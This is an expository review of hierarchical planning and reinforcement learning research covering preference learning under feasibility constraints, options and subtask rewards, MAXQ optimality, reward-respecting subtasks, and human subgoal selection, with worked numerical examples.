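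How often someone chooses an option is a poor guide to preference when the available options change. Someone who took the bus on nine trips out of ten may prefer buses, or the train may have run only once. *Learning User Plan Preferences Obfuscated by Feasibility Constraints* (Li, Cushing and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a poor graduate student who would rather fly but usually drives. A program that copies the student's habits will predict the next trip well as long as money stays short, but it will still choose driving if a grant pays for travel.

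Their correction requires a record of which other plans were possible on each trip. It then compares two plans only in situations where both were available. They illustrate this with two sets of choices. The table shows both sets and adds the raw totals.

| | Plane | Train | Bike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips when plane and train were possible | 3 | 1 | – |
| Trips when train and bike were possible | – | 5 | 1 |
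| Raw total | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Corrected weight | 15 | 5 | 1 |

When both the plane and the train were possible, the traveller chose the plane three times as often, although the raw count seems to show a two-to-one preference for the train. The traveller also chose the train over the bike five to one, so the inferred preference for the plane over the bike, after correction, is fifteen to one. If no chain of shared options connects two plans, the program reports the preference as unknown.

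The fuller account by Li, Cushing and colleagues (2010), in *Learning Probabilistic Hierarchical Task Networks to Capture User Preferences*, shows why this works. Let *U*(*p*) be the strength of the user's preference for plan *p*, and let *F* be the set of plans possible on one trip. The user picks *p* with probability *U*(*p*) divided by the sum of *U* over all the plans in *F*. For two plans in the same set, the sum cancels:

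P(plane | *F*) / P(train | *F*) = *U*(plane) / *U*(train)

So the ratio of choices reveals the ratio of preferences, whatever else was on offer.

To measure the effect, the researchers simulated users with known preferences and made the plans those users liked least possible most often. They then had the learner predict which plan in a pair the user would prefer. A right answer scored 1, a wrong answer −1, and no answer 0, so random guessing would average 0.

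| Simulated user | Training records | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 550 | 0.342 | 0.847 |
| Gold mining | 600 | 0.605 | 0.706 |

The uncorrected learner always answered, so its score of 0.342 means it was right about two-thirds of the time. For randomly generated users, the corrected learner came close to a perfect score with enough data, while the uncorrected one did slightly worse than guessing. Because the simulation was designed to make feasibility conflict with preference, the correction probably helped more than it would with a typical traveller's records.

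The correction depends on assumptions that can be built into a simulation. It assumes that what people want doesn't depend on what they can get, though Li and colleagues mention a counterexample, the fox in Aesop's fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A student who has never been able to afford a flight may have come to dislike flying, and the program would record the dislike without its cause. The program also needs a record of which options the student knew about. If a cheap flight was available but the student hadn't heard of it, the program would count driving as evidence against flying. The learned network also can't in general express a conditional preference, such as for trains over planes when in Europe. Li and colleagues left tests with real users for later.

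### Asking an expert during planning

A planner can query an expert for preferences instead of inferring them. *Preference-Guided Planning* (Das, Doppa and colleagues, 2018) describes PGPlanner, which is built on the Java version of SHOP2 and queries an expert when it is uncertain which method to use. It scores each applicable method by trying it out for a few steps. The score is 1/*L* + 1/*D* + *A*, where *L* is the length of the trial plan, *D* is the number of goals still unmet, and *A* is the number of stored preferences for the method minus the number against it. PGPlanner then turns the scores into probabilities and queries the expert if their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread, exceeds 0.5.

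When two methods are equally good, each has probability 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69 (using natural logarithms), so the planner asks the expert. If the expert prefers one and rejects the other, their scores differ by 2. The preferred method's probability rises to 0.88 and the entropy falls to 0.37, so the planner won't ask about the same choice again.

Das and colleagues tested PGPlanner on 190 problems in 12 domains, giving the planners ten minutes per domain. PGPlanner solved more problems than planners that received all their preferences in advance, asked for them at random times, or had none, and its plans were shorter on average. When a preference applied, it changed PGPlanner's decision 86.88 percent of the time, compared with 77.17 percent for preferences given in advance. The gap was over 20 percentage points in the card game Freecell and one point in the Rockets domain. The researchers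 acted as the expert themselves, so the experiments didn't test how well someone unfamiliar with the planner would answer its questions.

These preferences are mostly search advice. Das and colleagues say the preferences guide the search and do not define the best plan, which in the experiments was the shortest. One piece of advice for the Towers of Hanoi puzzle was to avoid empty pegs if possible. Users have no reason to care about empty pegs in themselves, but avoiding them tends to lead to a shorter solution.

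The scoring formula still trades the expert's preferences against plan length in a way that could matter to a traveller. One stored preference adds 1 to a method's score, while cutting a trial plan from 20 steps to 10 adds only 0.05, so the expert's preference counts far more than length. Because length has so little effect, the planner will also ask, when far from the goal, about almost any two methods on which it has no advice, whether or not the difference matters to anyone. Language-model agents that ask clarifying questions must also decide which choices justify interrupting the user.

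### Repairing the methods

All these planners depend on the available methods, so another approach is to improve the methods. *Refining HTN Methods via Task Insertion with Preferences* (Xiao, Wan and colleagues, 2019) uses task insertion to find steps missing from a method. In the paper's example, a method for sending a package by air consists of loading it onto a plane, flying it and unloading it. The method fails if the plane is at another airport. The paper's program, MethodRefine, finds a plan in which the plane first flies to the package's airport. It then adds a new version of the method that includes this flight.

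The "preferences" in the title concern which method to repair. The missing flight could belong to the method for air shipping or to the broader one for shipping between cities. The program takes as input a ranking of the methods by how likely they are to be incomplete, and Xiao and colleagues rank those for more detailed tasks first. This ranking is a factual guess about where people forget things when they write methods, so experiments can test it.

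The researchers removed steps from working methods in three domains, repaired the methods using up to 50 training problems, and tested them on 50 new ones per domain. With one basic action missing from each method that had one, the program learned two repaired methods that solved all the test problems. With two missing, it learned more than ten in the Blocks World domain and still failed on some problems. Ranking detailed tasks first worked better than the reverse order or no order, because repairs to broader methods tended to fit only the case that prompted them.

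Solving more problems doesn't show that the author would approve of the added steps. Suppose a traveller has no cash for the bus, and the domain has one action for withdrawing cash and another for selling a phone. Either action would repair the plan in one step, and the ranking of methods doesn't distinguish between them. If the search finds the sale first, MethodRefine can add it to the bus method, making it available to every later traveller who is short of cash.

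## What the mathematics of options leaves open

Under certain conditions, adding options to an agent's ordinary actions doesn't change the highest total reward it can reach. Many agents don't meet those conditions, and this mathematical result covers only what the reward measures. Where it applies, it supports the view that a reinforcement learner leaves fewer decisions to its designer than a planner with written methods does. The learner's reward ranks every course of action, including ones the designer never thought of, so the learner could in principle discover hitchhiking by itself.

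### Options and option rewards

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an option as a triple ⟨*I*, *π*, *β*⟩, where *I* is the set of states in which the option may start, *π* is its policy, and *β* is its termination condition. In each state the option reaches, *π* gives the probability of each action, and *β* gives the probability that the option stops.

An option for opening a door might start only where there is a door, reach for the knob, turn it, and stop once the door is open. A primitive action also fits the definition, as an option that always stops after one step.

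The termination condition often contains a choice that the task leaves open. In another of their examples, an option moves a robot arm and stops when the arm is within some tolerance of its target. The right tolerance depends on what the arm is holding and who is standing next to it. Time limits raise a similar issue. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes two ways to keep an option to about *H* steps: a clock that stops it after *H* steps, or a 1/*H* chance of stopping at each step. If nothing else stops the option, both give an average of *H* steps. With *H* = 10, though, about one run in eight lasts more than 20 steps under the constant chance (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12) and none does under the clock, which may matter to someone waiting for the robot.

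The triple contains no measure of how well an option is doing. Many designers add one, which Klissarov and colleagues call an option reward. This form of subtask score is a function *r*ᵒ : *S* × *A* → ℝ that assigns a number to each action in each state while option *o* is in use. The learner then looks for the policy that collects the most option reward. For the door, a penalty of 1 per step produces a fast option, and an added penalty for force produces a gentle one. A task reward that covers only the delivery of a parcel doesn't determine how hard the robot should push.

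Not every option has such a reward. Some designers write the policy as code or have the agent copy demonstrations, and others use algorithms with built-in criteria for discovering options.

### Why extra options leave the optimum unchanged

Let *V\**(*s*) be the highest expected total reward an agent can get from state *s* with primitive actions, and *V\**_*O*(*s*) the highest it can get by choosing only from a set of options *O*. If *O* includes every primitive action, then for every state

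*V\**_*O*(*s*) = *V\**(*s*).

Adding longer options to an agent's primitive actions doesn't change the optimum. The optimum can't fall, because the agent is free to ignore the options, and it can't rise, because running an option consists of taking primitive actions one after another. The agent may behave differently in the same state depending on which option is running, but this gives it no advantage in the standard setting, a Markov decision process, because the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next.

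So a designer who adds a bad option to a complete set of primitive actions does no lasting harm, provided the agent learns for long enough to discover that it is bad. An HTN author has no such guarantee, since a planner without task insertion can't use an action that the methods leave out. On this view, options are search advice that helps the agent find good behaviour sooner, while the task reward alone determines what counts as good.

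### Restricted options and limited time

If the agent can use only its options, the equation becomes an inequality, *V\**_*O*(*s*) ≤ *V\**(*s*). Sutton and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. Each primitive action moves the agent one cell, in the intended direction two-thirds of the time and in one of the other three directions otherwise. The designers also supplied eight options, two per room, each taking the agent to one of the room's hallways.

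When the goal was a hallway, planning with the hallway options alone produced a complete optimal policy after two rounds of calculation. By then, planning with primitive actions had found correct values only for cells within two steps of the goal. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the hallway options alone couldn't produce a full plan, because none of them stops there. A learning agent with only these options sometimes reached the goal by chance while running between hallways, but in the long run it did worse than agents with primitive actions. If two people shared this agent, and one always sent it to hallways while the other always sent it to a desk in the middle of a room, the second person would therefore get worse service.

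Keeping the primitive actions removes that limit, but agents still have finite time. When the planner had both primitive actions and options, and the goal was in the middle of a room, its third round found a route from one corner that went up to a hallway and then back down to the goal. The fourth round found a more direct route. If the planner had stopped after three rounds, it would have kept the detour, which it found only because the designers had made hallways easy to reach.

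Options also affect what a learning agent tries. In the four rooms, agents with hallway options reached the goal much sooner, even on their first attempt. But Klissarov and colleagues warn that a hierarchy that doesn't suit the environment can cause "pathologically bad exploration". If an agent keeps its primitive actions, the optimum is the same whether or not the hierarchy suits the environment, but that result doesn't bound how long the agent will take to find it.

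### A room with two exits

When a subtask can end in more than one state, its score has to rank those states. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 1999) analyses this problem for the MAXQ method. The programmer defines each subtask by the states in which it ends, the actions it may use, and a pseudo-reward that rates each end state, and the learner works out the policy.

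Suppose a robot has to leave a room and reach a goal outside, and each step carries a penalty of 1. The left exit is 3 steps from the robot and 10 steps from the goal. The right exit is 6 steps from the robot and 2 steps from the goal. The subtask "leave the room" ends at either exit.

| | Left exit | Right exit |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward for the whole trip | −13 | **−8** |
| Subtask total if both exits score 0 | **−3** | −6 |
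| Subtask total if the exits score −10 and −2 | −13 | **−8** |

With both exits scored at 0, the robot goes left and takes 13 steps instead of 8. Dietterich calls such a policy recursively optimal, meaning that each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it. It is not hierarchically optimal, because another policy allowed by the same hierarchy earns a higher total reward. If the scores match the true reward for the rest of the trip, −10 and −2, the subtask's ranking agrees with the full task's and the robot goes right.

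A programmer who enters 0 for both exits is treating them as equally good, even if the aim was to leave the question open. Any other pair of equal scores would have the same effect, since only the difference matters. From this starting point, the right exit's score must be more than 3 higher than the other's to make up for the longer walk.

Dietterich acknowledges that the programmer has to guess these values. In practice, he gave every acceptable ending 0 and every other ending a fixed penalty such as −100, which worked very well on the problems he tried. This scheme rates all acceptable endings equally. The penalty also determines how persistent the robot is, because at a cost of 1 per step it will walk almost 100 extra steps to avoid giving up.

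Recursive optimality lets the robot learn a subtask once and reuse it anywhere, since the solution doesn't depend on what comes next. Repaired scores remove this advantage. If the next goal is 2 steps beyond the left exit and 10 beyond the right, the robot still goes right under scores of −10 and −2, taking 16 steps instead of 5.

Programmers can avoid this in several ways, each with its own cost:

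- They can make the destination an input to the subtask. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes this as a way for a designer to enable hierarchical optimality selectively. The robot then has to learn which exit suits each destination.
- They can define one subtask for each exit. The level above then compares −13 with −8 and chooses the right exit. Someone has to think of both exits in advance.
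- They can have an algorithm revise the guesses. Dietterich cites one by Dean and Lin that converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but it has to solve the whole problem repeatedly and isn't always faster than learning without a hierarchy.

Keeping the primitive actions available at the top level would also make the 8-step trip possible. But suppose an untrained robot chooses at random among four primitive moves and one "leave the room" option that always goes left. It has a 1 in 5 chance of starting with the option. If the right exit is six steps away in a straight line, the chance of walking directly to it is (1/5)⁶, or 1 in 15,625. The robot may also reach the right exit by a less direct route, but it will probably learn a lot about the left exit first.

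The way the algorithm breaks ties can also affect the route. If both exits are 4 steps away and both score 0, going left and going right are equally good for the subtask, but the whole trip takes 14 steps by the left exit and 6 by the right. MAXQ breaks ties by a fixed, arbitrary order of actions. Dietterich needs such an order to prove that learning converges to a single policy, because each way of breaking a tie creates a different problem for the level above. The robot's route then depends on which action comes first in a list, much as the order of branches in a JSHOP2 method can decide between a bus and a train.

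Some badly chosen subtask endings are simply mistakes, because they produce behavior nobody would want. In Dietterich's maze, a robot must get from a left-hand room to a goal in a right-hand room. If the subtask for the right-hand room ends successfully either at the goal or on leaving the room, the robot heads for whichever is nearest, usually a door. It then goes back and forth between the rooms forever. Dietterich calls this definition "very natural", since it closely resembles the one for the left-hand room.

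### Finishing a subtask that has lost its point

Even with well-chosen subtasks, an agent can lose reward by always finishing one before choosing another. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, compare agents that run each subtask to its end with agents that choose a subtask again at every step. They separate the loss caused by how the agent acts after training from the loss caused by how it was assumed to act during training.

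In the example, an agent on a grid must walk around an obstacle by a left or a right corridor. Each step reduces the total reward by 1, and certain cells have a 50% chance of moving the agent further without using a step. The table gives the expected total reward.

| What the policy for choosing subtasks is best for | Agent finishes each subtask | Agent chooses again at every step |
|---|---|---|
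| Finishing each subtask | *C* = −12 | *B* = −11 |
| Choosing again at every step | *D* = −14 | *A* = −8 |

In the −12 case, the agent is walking to a subgoal in the left corridor when a random event can carry it one cell past. An agent that must reach the subgoal turns back, while one that can choose again carries on and saves two steps. The event happens half the time, so the average gain is one step. The −8 policy uses the right corridor, where one cell has an even chance of carrying the agent to the far end. The agent steps off that cell and back on until this happens. An agent with the same policy that must finish every subtask would then walk four cells back from the far end to an unfinished subgoal, which is why *D* is the worst of the four.

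By the theorem, *A* ≥ *B* ≥ *C* ≥ *D* for any hierarchy with two levels. *A* ≥ *B* and *C* ≥ *D* hold because each policy is the best for its own way of acting. *B* ≥ *C* holds because an agent that may choose again can still choose to continue, so it switches only when something better is available. The total loss from insisting on finishing is *A* − *C*, which is 4 steps here. Training accounts for 3 (*A* − *B*) and acting for 1 (*B* − *C*).

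The theorem assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next, and that the subtasks and all the other policies stay fixed. The general proof also assumes that rewards are bounded and that the task always has at least some minimum chance of ending. With more than two levels, *B* ≥ *C* requires that every subtask available to a lower task also be directly available to the task above it. Liu and Jing give a counterexample without this condition, in which choosing again from the top makes things worse because the lower tasks are guided by their own rewards.

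They also measured losses in trained agents. One set of experiments used Option-Critic, an algorithm that learns its options, in a four-room grid with random disturbances. In the "slip" version a disturbance moves the agent to a neighbouring cell, and in the "teleport" version it can move the agent anywhere. These are the average steps to the goal with eight options and a one-in-three chance of a disturbance.

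| | Finishes each option | Same training, chooses again at every step | Trained for choosing again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 28.9 | 23.4 | 16.8 |
| Teleport | 131.3 | 104.8 | 69.1 |

The averages ranked in the same order in all twelve settings tested, though with four options the results varied widely between trained policies. Because training was limited, these differences don't measure the gaps in the theorem, which compares optimal policies. The size of the loss also depended on how unpredictable the environment was. In a simulated task for a four-legged robot, letting the trained agent choose again at every step raised its success rate from 49.1 to 72.1 percent with random disturbances, but only from 91.7 to 94.0 percent in the ordinary version.

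Finishing options still helps during training. In the settings Liu and Jing plotted, agents that chose again at every step from the start of training learned less well, because they rarely followed an option long enough to learn from it. Their more successful method for training agents to choose again therefore had the agents finish each option while collecting experience. Other researchers have agents learn when to stop each option.

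### Inefficiency and value judgments

All the losses so far are inefficiencies. The reward in the two-exit room is −1 per step, so the stated goal and the facts are enough to show that 8 steps are better than 13. If a robot takes 13, its subtask is badly scored, and anyone who accepts the goal would agree to correct the scoring.

The same fault can sacrifice something people care about more than steps. Suppose the robot works in a hospital at night, the route beyond the left exit passes sleeping patients, and the designer has put a penalty of 20 for waking them into the task reward. The left route is now worth −33 and the right one −8. A subtask that scores both exits 0 still sends the robot left, because the penalty falls outside the subtask. The subtask scores therefore override a preference the designer wrote into the goal. The repair is the same as before, with scores of −30 for the left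 exit and −2 for the right.

No such repair is available if nobody mentioned the patients. If we remove the penalty and shorten the left route so that the goal is 5 steps beyond the exit, both routes take 8 steps and the task reward rates them equally. With both exits scored 0, the robot always goes left because that exit is nearer. Its policy is both recursively and hierarchically optimal, and making every primitive action available would leave the optimal return at −8. Accurate exit scores of −5 and −2 don't help either, because the routes then tie and the order of actions decides between them. Whether to let the patients sleep is a value judgment, and here either the subtask scores or the tie-break settles it.

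The reward would leave a learner without options facing the same tie, and it might also go left, so options aren't the only way for an unstated preference to get in. But a learner without options breaks the tie for one task at a time. A designer who reuses "leave the room" in a hundred delivery tasks sends the robot past the patients whenever the left exit is nearer, even in tasks where the right exit would have been quicker.

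Liu and Jing's theorem has the same limit, which here can favour the agent that switches. Suppose a cleaning robot earns reward for each patch of dirt it removes and chooses again at every step, so it can leave a room whenever it notices a dirtier one. If the theorem's conditions hold, it will collect at least as much reward as a robot that finishes each room first. The people in the building may still prefer three clean rooms to six half-clean ones, but that preference affects the comparison only if the designer has also rewarded finished rooms.

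## Experiments on how subgoals are discovered, in learning agents and in people

In the four-room experiments, the designers decided that hallways were worth reaching. Other researchers have written algorithms that find subgoals without this input. The designer of such an algorithm chooses a criterion for finding subgoals instead of listing them, and different criteria produce different subgoals on the same map. Klissarov and colleagues write that it is still unclear what makes a structure good. Psychologists have tested which criterion best matches the subgoals that people choose.

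### Five criteria in one corridor

Suppose five rooms, A to E, lie in a row, each joined to the next, and walking costs the same everywhere.

A bottleneck is a state that many routes pass through. One way to find bottlenecks is betweenness centrality, which measures how often a state lies on the shortest path between two others. In a row of five rooms, A to E, room C lies between four pairs (A–D, A–E, B–D and B–E), while B and D lie between three pairs each, so C becomes the subgoal. The algorithm then typically trains an option to reach C quickly, using a reward of −1 per step. Because the count treats all trips as equally important, it selects C even if the only trip anyone makes is from A to C, where the room on the way is B.

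Eigenoptions follow the large-scale shape of the map. The algorithm computes patterns, called eigenvectors, from the way the states connect. Each pattern assigns a number to every state, and the first few change gradually across the whole map. The reward for a step is

**e** · (**x**(*S*ₜ) − **x**(*S*ₜ₋₁)),

where **e** is the pattern and **x** is the list of features describing a state. If the features simply identify the room, this is the change in the pattern's number. One pattern for the corridor is 0.95, 0.59, 0, −0.59, −0.95. An agent following it walks to room A and stops, and with the signs reversed it walks to E. Bottleneck methods therefore choose the middle of the corridor and eigenoptions choose the ends.

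Diversity methods reward behaviour that an observer could tell apart. In a common version, an agent running option *k* in state *s* receives log *q*(*k* | *s*) − log *p*(*k*), where *p* is the probability of picking option *k* and *q* is the probability a trained observer gives to *k* from the state alone. With two equally likely options, the reward is 0.69 when the observer gives the correct option a probability of 1, and 0 when it gives each option a probability of 0.5. Two options could earn 0.69 by going to opposite ends of the corridor, or just as easily by one breaking a vase and the other leaving it whole.

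Some methods store a whole state that the agent once found interesting and train an option to recreate it. The subgoal might be room D with its door ajar and its lamp on. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris, 2026) compares this to someone who learns to balance a bicycle and then tries to recreate the weather and the colour of their T-shirt as well as their speed.

Reward-respecting subtasks keep the reward of the original task and add a bonus for stopping in a state with a chosen feature. In the corridor, the feature could be any room, so the choice of feature determines the subgoal. Keeping the original reward mainly affects how the agent gets there.

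### Reaching the hallway by the expensive route

Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this criterion because most earlier subtasks ignored the reward of the original task. They illustrated the problem with two rooms joined by a hallway. This is a smaller, invented version of their map:

```
.  .  .  .  .  #  .  .
S  x  x  x  .  H  .  G
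.  .  .  .  .  #  .  .
```

The agent starts at S and has to reach G through the hallway H. The # cells are walls. The reward is -1 for entering a cell marked x, 1 for reaching G, and 0 for every other step. Rewards lose 1 percent of their value for each step of delay.

| Route | Steps to H | Steps to G | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the costly cells | 5 | 7 | −2.03 |
| Around them | 7 | 9 | **0.92** |

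The hallway is a good subgoal because every route to G passes through it. But an option trained to reach it in the fewest steps goes through the penalized cells. An agent that used this option and then walked to G would earn less than the 0 it would get by never leaving S.

To define a reward-respecting subtask, Sutton and colleagues assume that the agent estimates the value of a state as a weighted sum of its features, **w** · **x**(*s*). If the subtask is to attain feature *i*, the value of stopping in state *s* is

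*z*(*s*) = **w** · **x**(*s*) + (*w̄*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ) *x*ᵢ(*s*).

Here *w*ᵢ is the feature's current weight, and *w̄*ᵢ, the bonus weight, is one of the highest values *w*ᵢ takes over time. The second term is the bonus. The option maximizes the reward it collects on the way plus the discounted value of stopping. For the hallway, *x*ᵢ is 1 at H and 0 elsewhere. With a bonus weight of 1 on the small map, the straight route to H is worth −2.01 and the route around is worth 0.94, so the option avoids the cells with negative reward.

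The bonus is deliberately separate from the task reward. Without it, stopping would be worth exactly what the agent already estimates, so the subtask would approximate the main task and solving it would add nothing new. Even a reward-respecting option therefore has a goal that the task reward doesn't contain, and someone has to decide what that goal is and how much it should count.

Sutton and colleagues tested four bonus weights on their own map.

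| Bonus weight | What the option did |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Avoided the costly field, and in the second room headed more for the goal than back to the hallway |
| 1 | Avoided the costly field on its way to the hallway |
| 10 | Behaved in between |
| 100 | Took the shortest path to the hallway |

Discounting explains the last row. One step of delay reduces a bonus of 100 by about 1, which is as much as a costly cell subtracts. On the small map, the straight route is better once the bonus weight exceeds about 155. A designer who sets the bonus high enough therefore gets the option that ignores costs again, even though the formula still includes costs.

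### How useful the options were for planning

The researchers then measured how much each kind of option helped a planner. The agent first wandered at random for 50,000 steps to learn a model of each action and option, which predicts the reward it will collect and where it will stop. The planner repeatedly updated its estimate of each state's value, *V*(*s*), using a version of the rule

*V*(*s*) ← max over *o* of [*r*(*s*, *o*) + Σ *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *o*) *V*(*s*′)],

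where *r* is the predicted reward of option *o* and *p* is the discounted chance of stopping in *s*′. An option affects the plan only in states where it attains the maximum. One that crosses a costly field has a low *r*, so it rarely does.

On the two-room map, the best route goes around the field and is worth 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.843. The planner eventually found this route with or without either option. It was much faster with the reward-respecting option than with primitive actions alone. The shortest-path option slowed it down, perhaps because the planner had to examine five possibilities in each state instead of four, and the fifth was seldom useful.

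Sutton and colleagues also compared four ways of producing options on a four-room map where, as in the earlier four-room experiments, moves did not always go in the intended direction. Each method supplied four options alongside the primitive actions. Planning was fastest with reward-respecting options, followed by shortest-path options to the hallways, eigenoptions, and options from Option-Critic. Planning with primitive actions alone started more slowly than with eigenoptions but finished slightly ahead of all four methods. They caution that this final lead may not be real, because they measured the planner's own value estimates, some of which exceeded the highest possible value.

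Option-Critic came last even though it learns only from the task reward, so respecting the reward is not enough to make an option useful. It learned good behaviour in the states it usually visited, but the planner needed good options across the whole map. It also adds no stopping bonus, and it rarely produced four distinct, useful options.

Both maps contained a costly region, where reward-respecting options should have the greatest advantage. Elsewhere on the four-room map, these options mostly took the shortest path too. They account only for costs that someone included in the reward, so in the hospital example the options would go past the sleeping patients whenever that way was shorter, unless a designer had penalized waking them.

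### Subgoals built from a few features

Unlike Sutton and colleagues, who change how an agent reaches a subgoal, Bagaria and colleagues change the criteria for having reached it. They argue that options that aim to recreate a whole state work in few situations. For example, if a robot's subgoal is to recreate the state in which it once held a cup at a cluttered table, the subgoal includes the position of everything else on the table, so the robot needs a new option whenever something moves.

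Their algorithm builds a subgoal from a few features of an image:

1. The agent uses an existing option to reach a subgoal and explores from there. It scores the novelty of each state at roughly 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of times it has seen similar states.
2. If the highest score is more than one standard deviation above the running average, the agent compares that state with dull ones from the same stretch of exploration.
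3. Image software splits the novel state into candidate features, such as a key or a door.
4. The agent works out which features account for the novelty. In the simpler version, it replaces one feature at a time with its counterpart from a dull state and keeps the feature if novelty drops by more than a set amount.
5. A new option earns a reward of 1 and stops when the kept features match closely enough. It ignores the rest of the image.

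Bagaria and colleagues tested this algorithm in a maze with a locked door, a taxi task and the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Over five training runs per environment, it achieved better final performance in all three than two learners without options and a version of the algorithm that had to match every pixel of the image.

An agent that reaches its subgoals more often also explores more and may find better subgoals. To rule out this explanation, the researchers gave the two option-learning agents the same set of novel states in *Montezuma's Revenge* and turned off further discovery. The agent that matched whole images scored 0, and the one that matched selected features scored about 1,100.

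### Deciding which features are relevant

In this algorithm, a feature is relevant if it explains why a state was new to the agent. Relevance therefore depends on what the agent has seen before, which may have little to do with what anyone wants from it. When the agent entered a new room in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the algorithm kept the parts of the image that identified the room and left out the number of lives remaining. An agent that arrives with one life left therefore completes the subtask as fully as one that arrives with five, though a player who wants to survive would care about the difference. Another subgoal was to pick up a key with exactly one life left, a condition few players would choose.

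Ignoring features also removes constraints. If the robot's subgoal includes only the cup in its gripper, the robot can use the same option at any table, but knocking a glass to the floor while grabbing the cup no longer counts as failure. The whole-state subgoal would have protected the glass, along with many things nobody cares about. Someone who wants a usable option that spares the glass has to specify that the glass matters, because selecting features by novelty would miss it if it was on the table all along.

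The designers also influence relevance through the rest of the system. The image software in these experiments tends to pick out objects, so a condition such as "nobody is waiting" would be hard to express. Bagaria and colleagues had to adjust the brightness of the images in *Montezuma's Revenge* because bright objects, such as a white skull, could bias the choice of features. They also report that some subgoals depended on things the agent couldn't control, such as moving enemies. A better system could fix these last two technical faults, but image processing can't determine whether the glass should count.

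Many other systems avoid the problem by having the designer choose the features, for example by defining a subgoal as a location on the map. Sutton and colleagues say their approach reduces option discovery to deciding which features to attain. This is a smaller problem, but solving it still requires the designer's judgment.

### Which places people choose as subgoals

*Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) proposes that people choose subgoals that make planning easier without making the result much worse. In the paper's example, someone going from work to the post office heads first for a familiar café because the rest of the route is easy to plan from there.

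In the model, a search algorithm finds a path from state *s* to subgoal *z*. The value of heading for *z* is

*R*(*s*, *z*) = −(expected number of steps) − (expected search time).

For each trip, the model adds these values along the best sequence of subgoals. It then averages over all the trips a person might make, and the best set of subgoals is the one with the highest average.

Suppose the direct route to the post office takes 10 steps and 30 units of search, and the route through the café takes 12 steps and 10 units of search (the figures are invented). The direct route is worth −40 and the café route −22, so the café is a good subgoal. The formula counts a unit of search as one step. If it counts as *c* steps, the values are −(10 + 30*c*) and −(12 + 10*c*), and the café route is better only when *c* is above 0.1. The map and the search algorithm determine the 0.1 threshold, but they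 don't determine *c*.

The researchers recruited people in the United States online. Of the 952 who finished, 806 navigated efficiently enough to meet a criterion fixed in advance. Each person learned one of 30 networks of eight places, shown as icons at random positions around a circle, by making trips between them. Participants then answered questions about ten trips, such as which place they would set as a subgoal and which they would visit along the way. Finally, they said which place they would choose for teleportation if they did the task again.

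The table shows how much better each theory predicted the answers than random choice did. The figures are likelihood-ratio statistics, and within a column, a higher figure means better predictions. The first three theories are versions of the model from Correa and colleagues with different search algorithms. Iterative deepening tries all paths up to a length limit, then raises the limit and starts again.

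| Theory | Subgoal | Place on the way | Teleportation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning cost, iterative deepening | 5,183 | 3,941 | 156 |
| Planning cost, breadth-first search | 4,413 | 3,403 | 55 |
| Planning cost, random walk | 687 | 1,822 | 40 |
| Shortest description of the best routes (Solway and colleagues, 2014) | 3,930 | 3,073 | 114 |
| Inferred clusters of places (Tomov and colleagues, 2020) | 3,679 | 3,056 | 102 |
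| Betweenness centrality | **5,598** | **4,666** | **307** |
| Number of connections | 2,534 | 1,923 | 116 |
| How often the person had visited the place | 3,223 | 2,673 | 103 |

Among the theories that explain what subgoals are for, planning cost with iterative deepening fits the results best, but betweenness centrality, which includes no measure of planning effort, fits better. Correa and colleagues suggest that people use betweenness centrality as a shortcut, because its predictions are similar to those of planning cost across all 11,117 possible networks of eight connected places. Alternatively, people may simply favour places that many routes pass through. The experiment can't separate these explanations well, so it is only indirect evidence that people choose subgoals to save effort.

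The answers were also only loosely related to how people had moved. When a trip had several equally short routes, the one a person took was consistent with the subgoal they later named 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 70.5 percent expected by chance. Correa and colleagues point out that several minutes separated the trips from the questions, which probably weakened the link. The instructions had suggested that setting subgoals might help, so the results are better evidence of which subgoals people choose than of whether they would plan this way unprompted.

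### Progress and effort in building towers

Binder, Mattar and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Select Subgoals That Balance Immediate and Future Cognitive Costs*, measured planning effort more directly. People rebuilt towers on a screen from rectangular blocks that they couldn't move once placed. A subgoal was a rectangular part of the tower, and its utility was

*U* = *P* − *λC*,

where *P* is the share of the tower it completes, *C* is the cost of planning it, and *λ* is the weight on that cost. The cost is the number of partial towers that a search program examines before it finds a solution.

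Suppose one subgoal completes 40 percent of the tower at a cost of 5, and another completes 20 percent at a cost of 1. The larger subgoal is better if *λ* is below 0.05, and the smaller one if *λ* is above 0.05.

The researchers first simulated three strategies on 500 towers, with *λ* set to 0.1 for the two that use it. The planning costs cover only towers that all three strategies could finish.

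| Strategy | Planning cost of the chosen subgoals | Towers that reached a dead end |
|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next subgoal | 13.58 | 68% |
| Considers the next two subgoals | 9.03 | 17% |
| Compares complete sequences of up to three subgoals | 8.64 | – |

Without subgoals, the program examined about 1,340 partial towers on average. Looking two subgoals ahead reduced later planning, but the program first had to evaluate about 1,141 possible subgoals instead of 111.

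Binder and colleagues then ran three experiments with people. In the first, 80 participants planned subgoals that came in pairs of equal size. The subgoal that the program found harder took people longer 66 percent of the time. In the second, 79 people saw such pairs and picked the easier subgoal 73 percent of the time. They took 6.7 seconds on average, less than earlier participants had needed to plan one of the two. Because the instructions asked them to pick the subgoal that seemed easier to complete quickly, this experiment shows that people can recognize effort without working out a full plan, but not that they prefer to avoid it.

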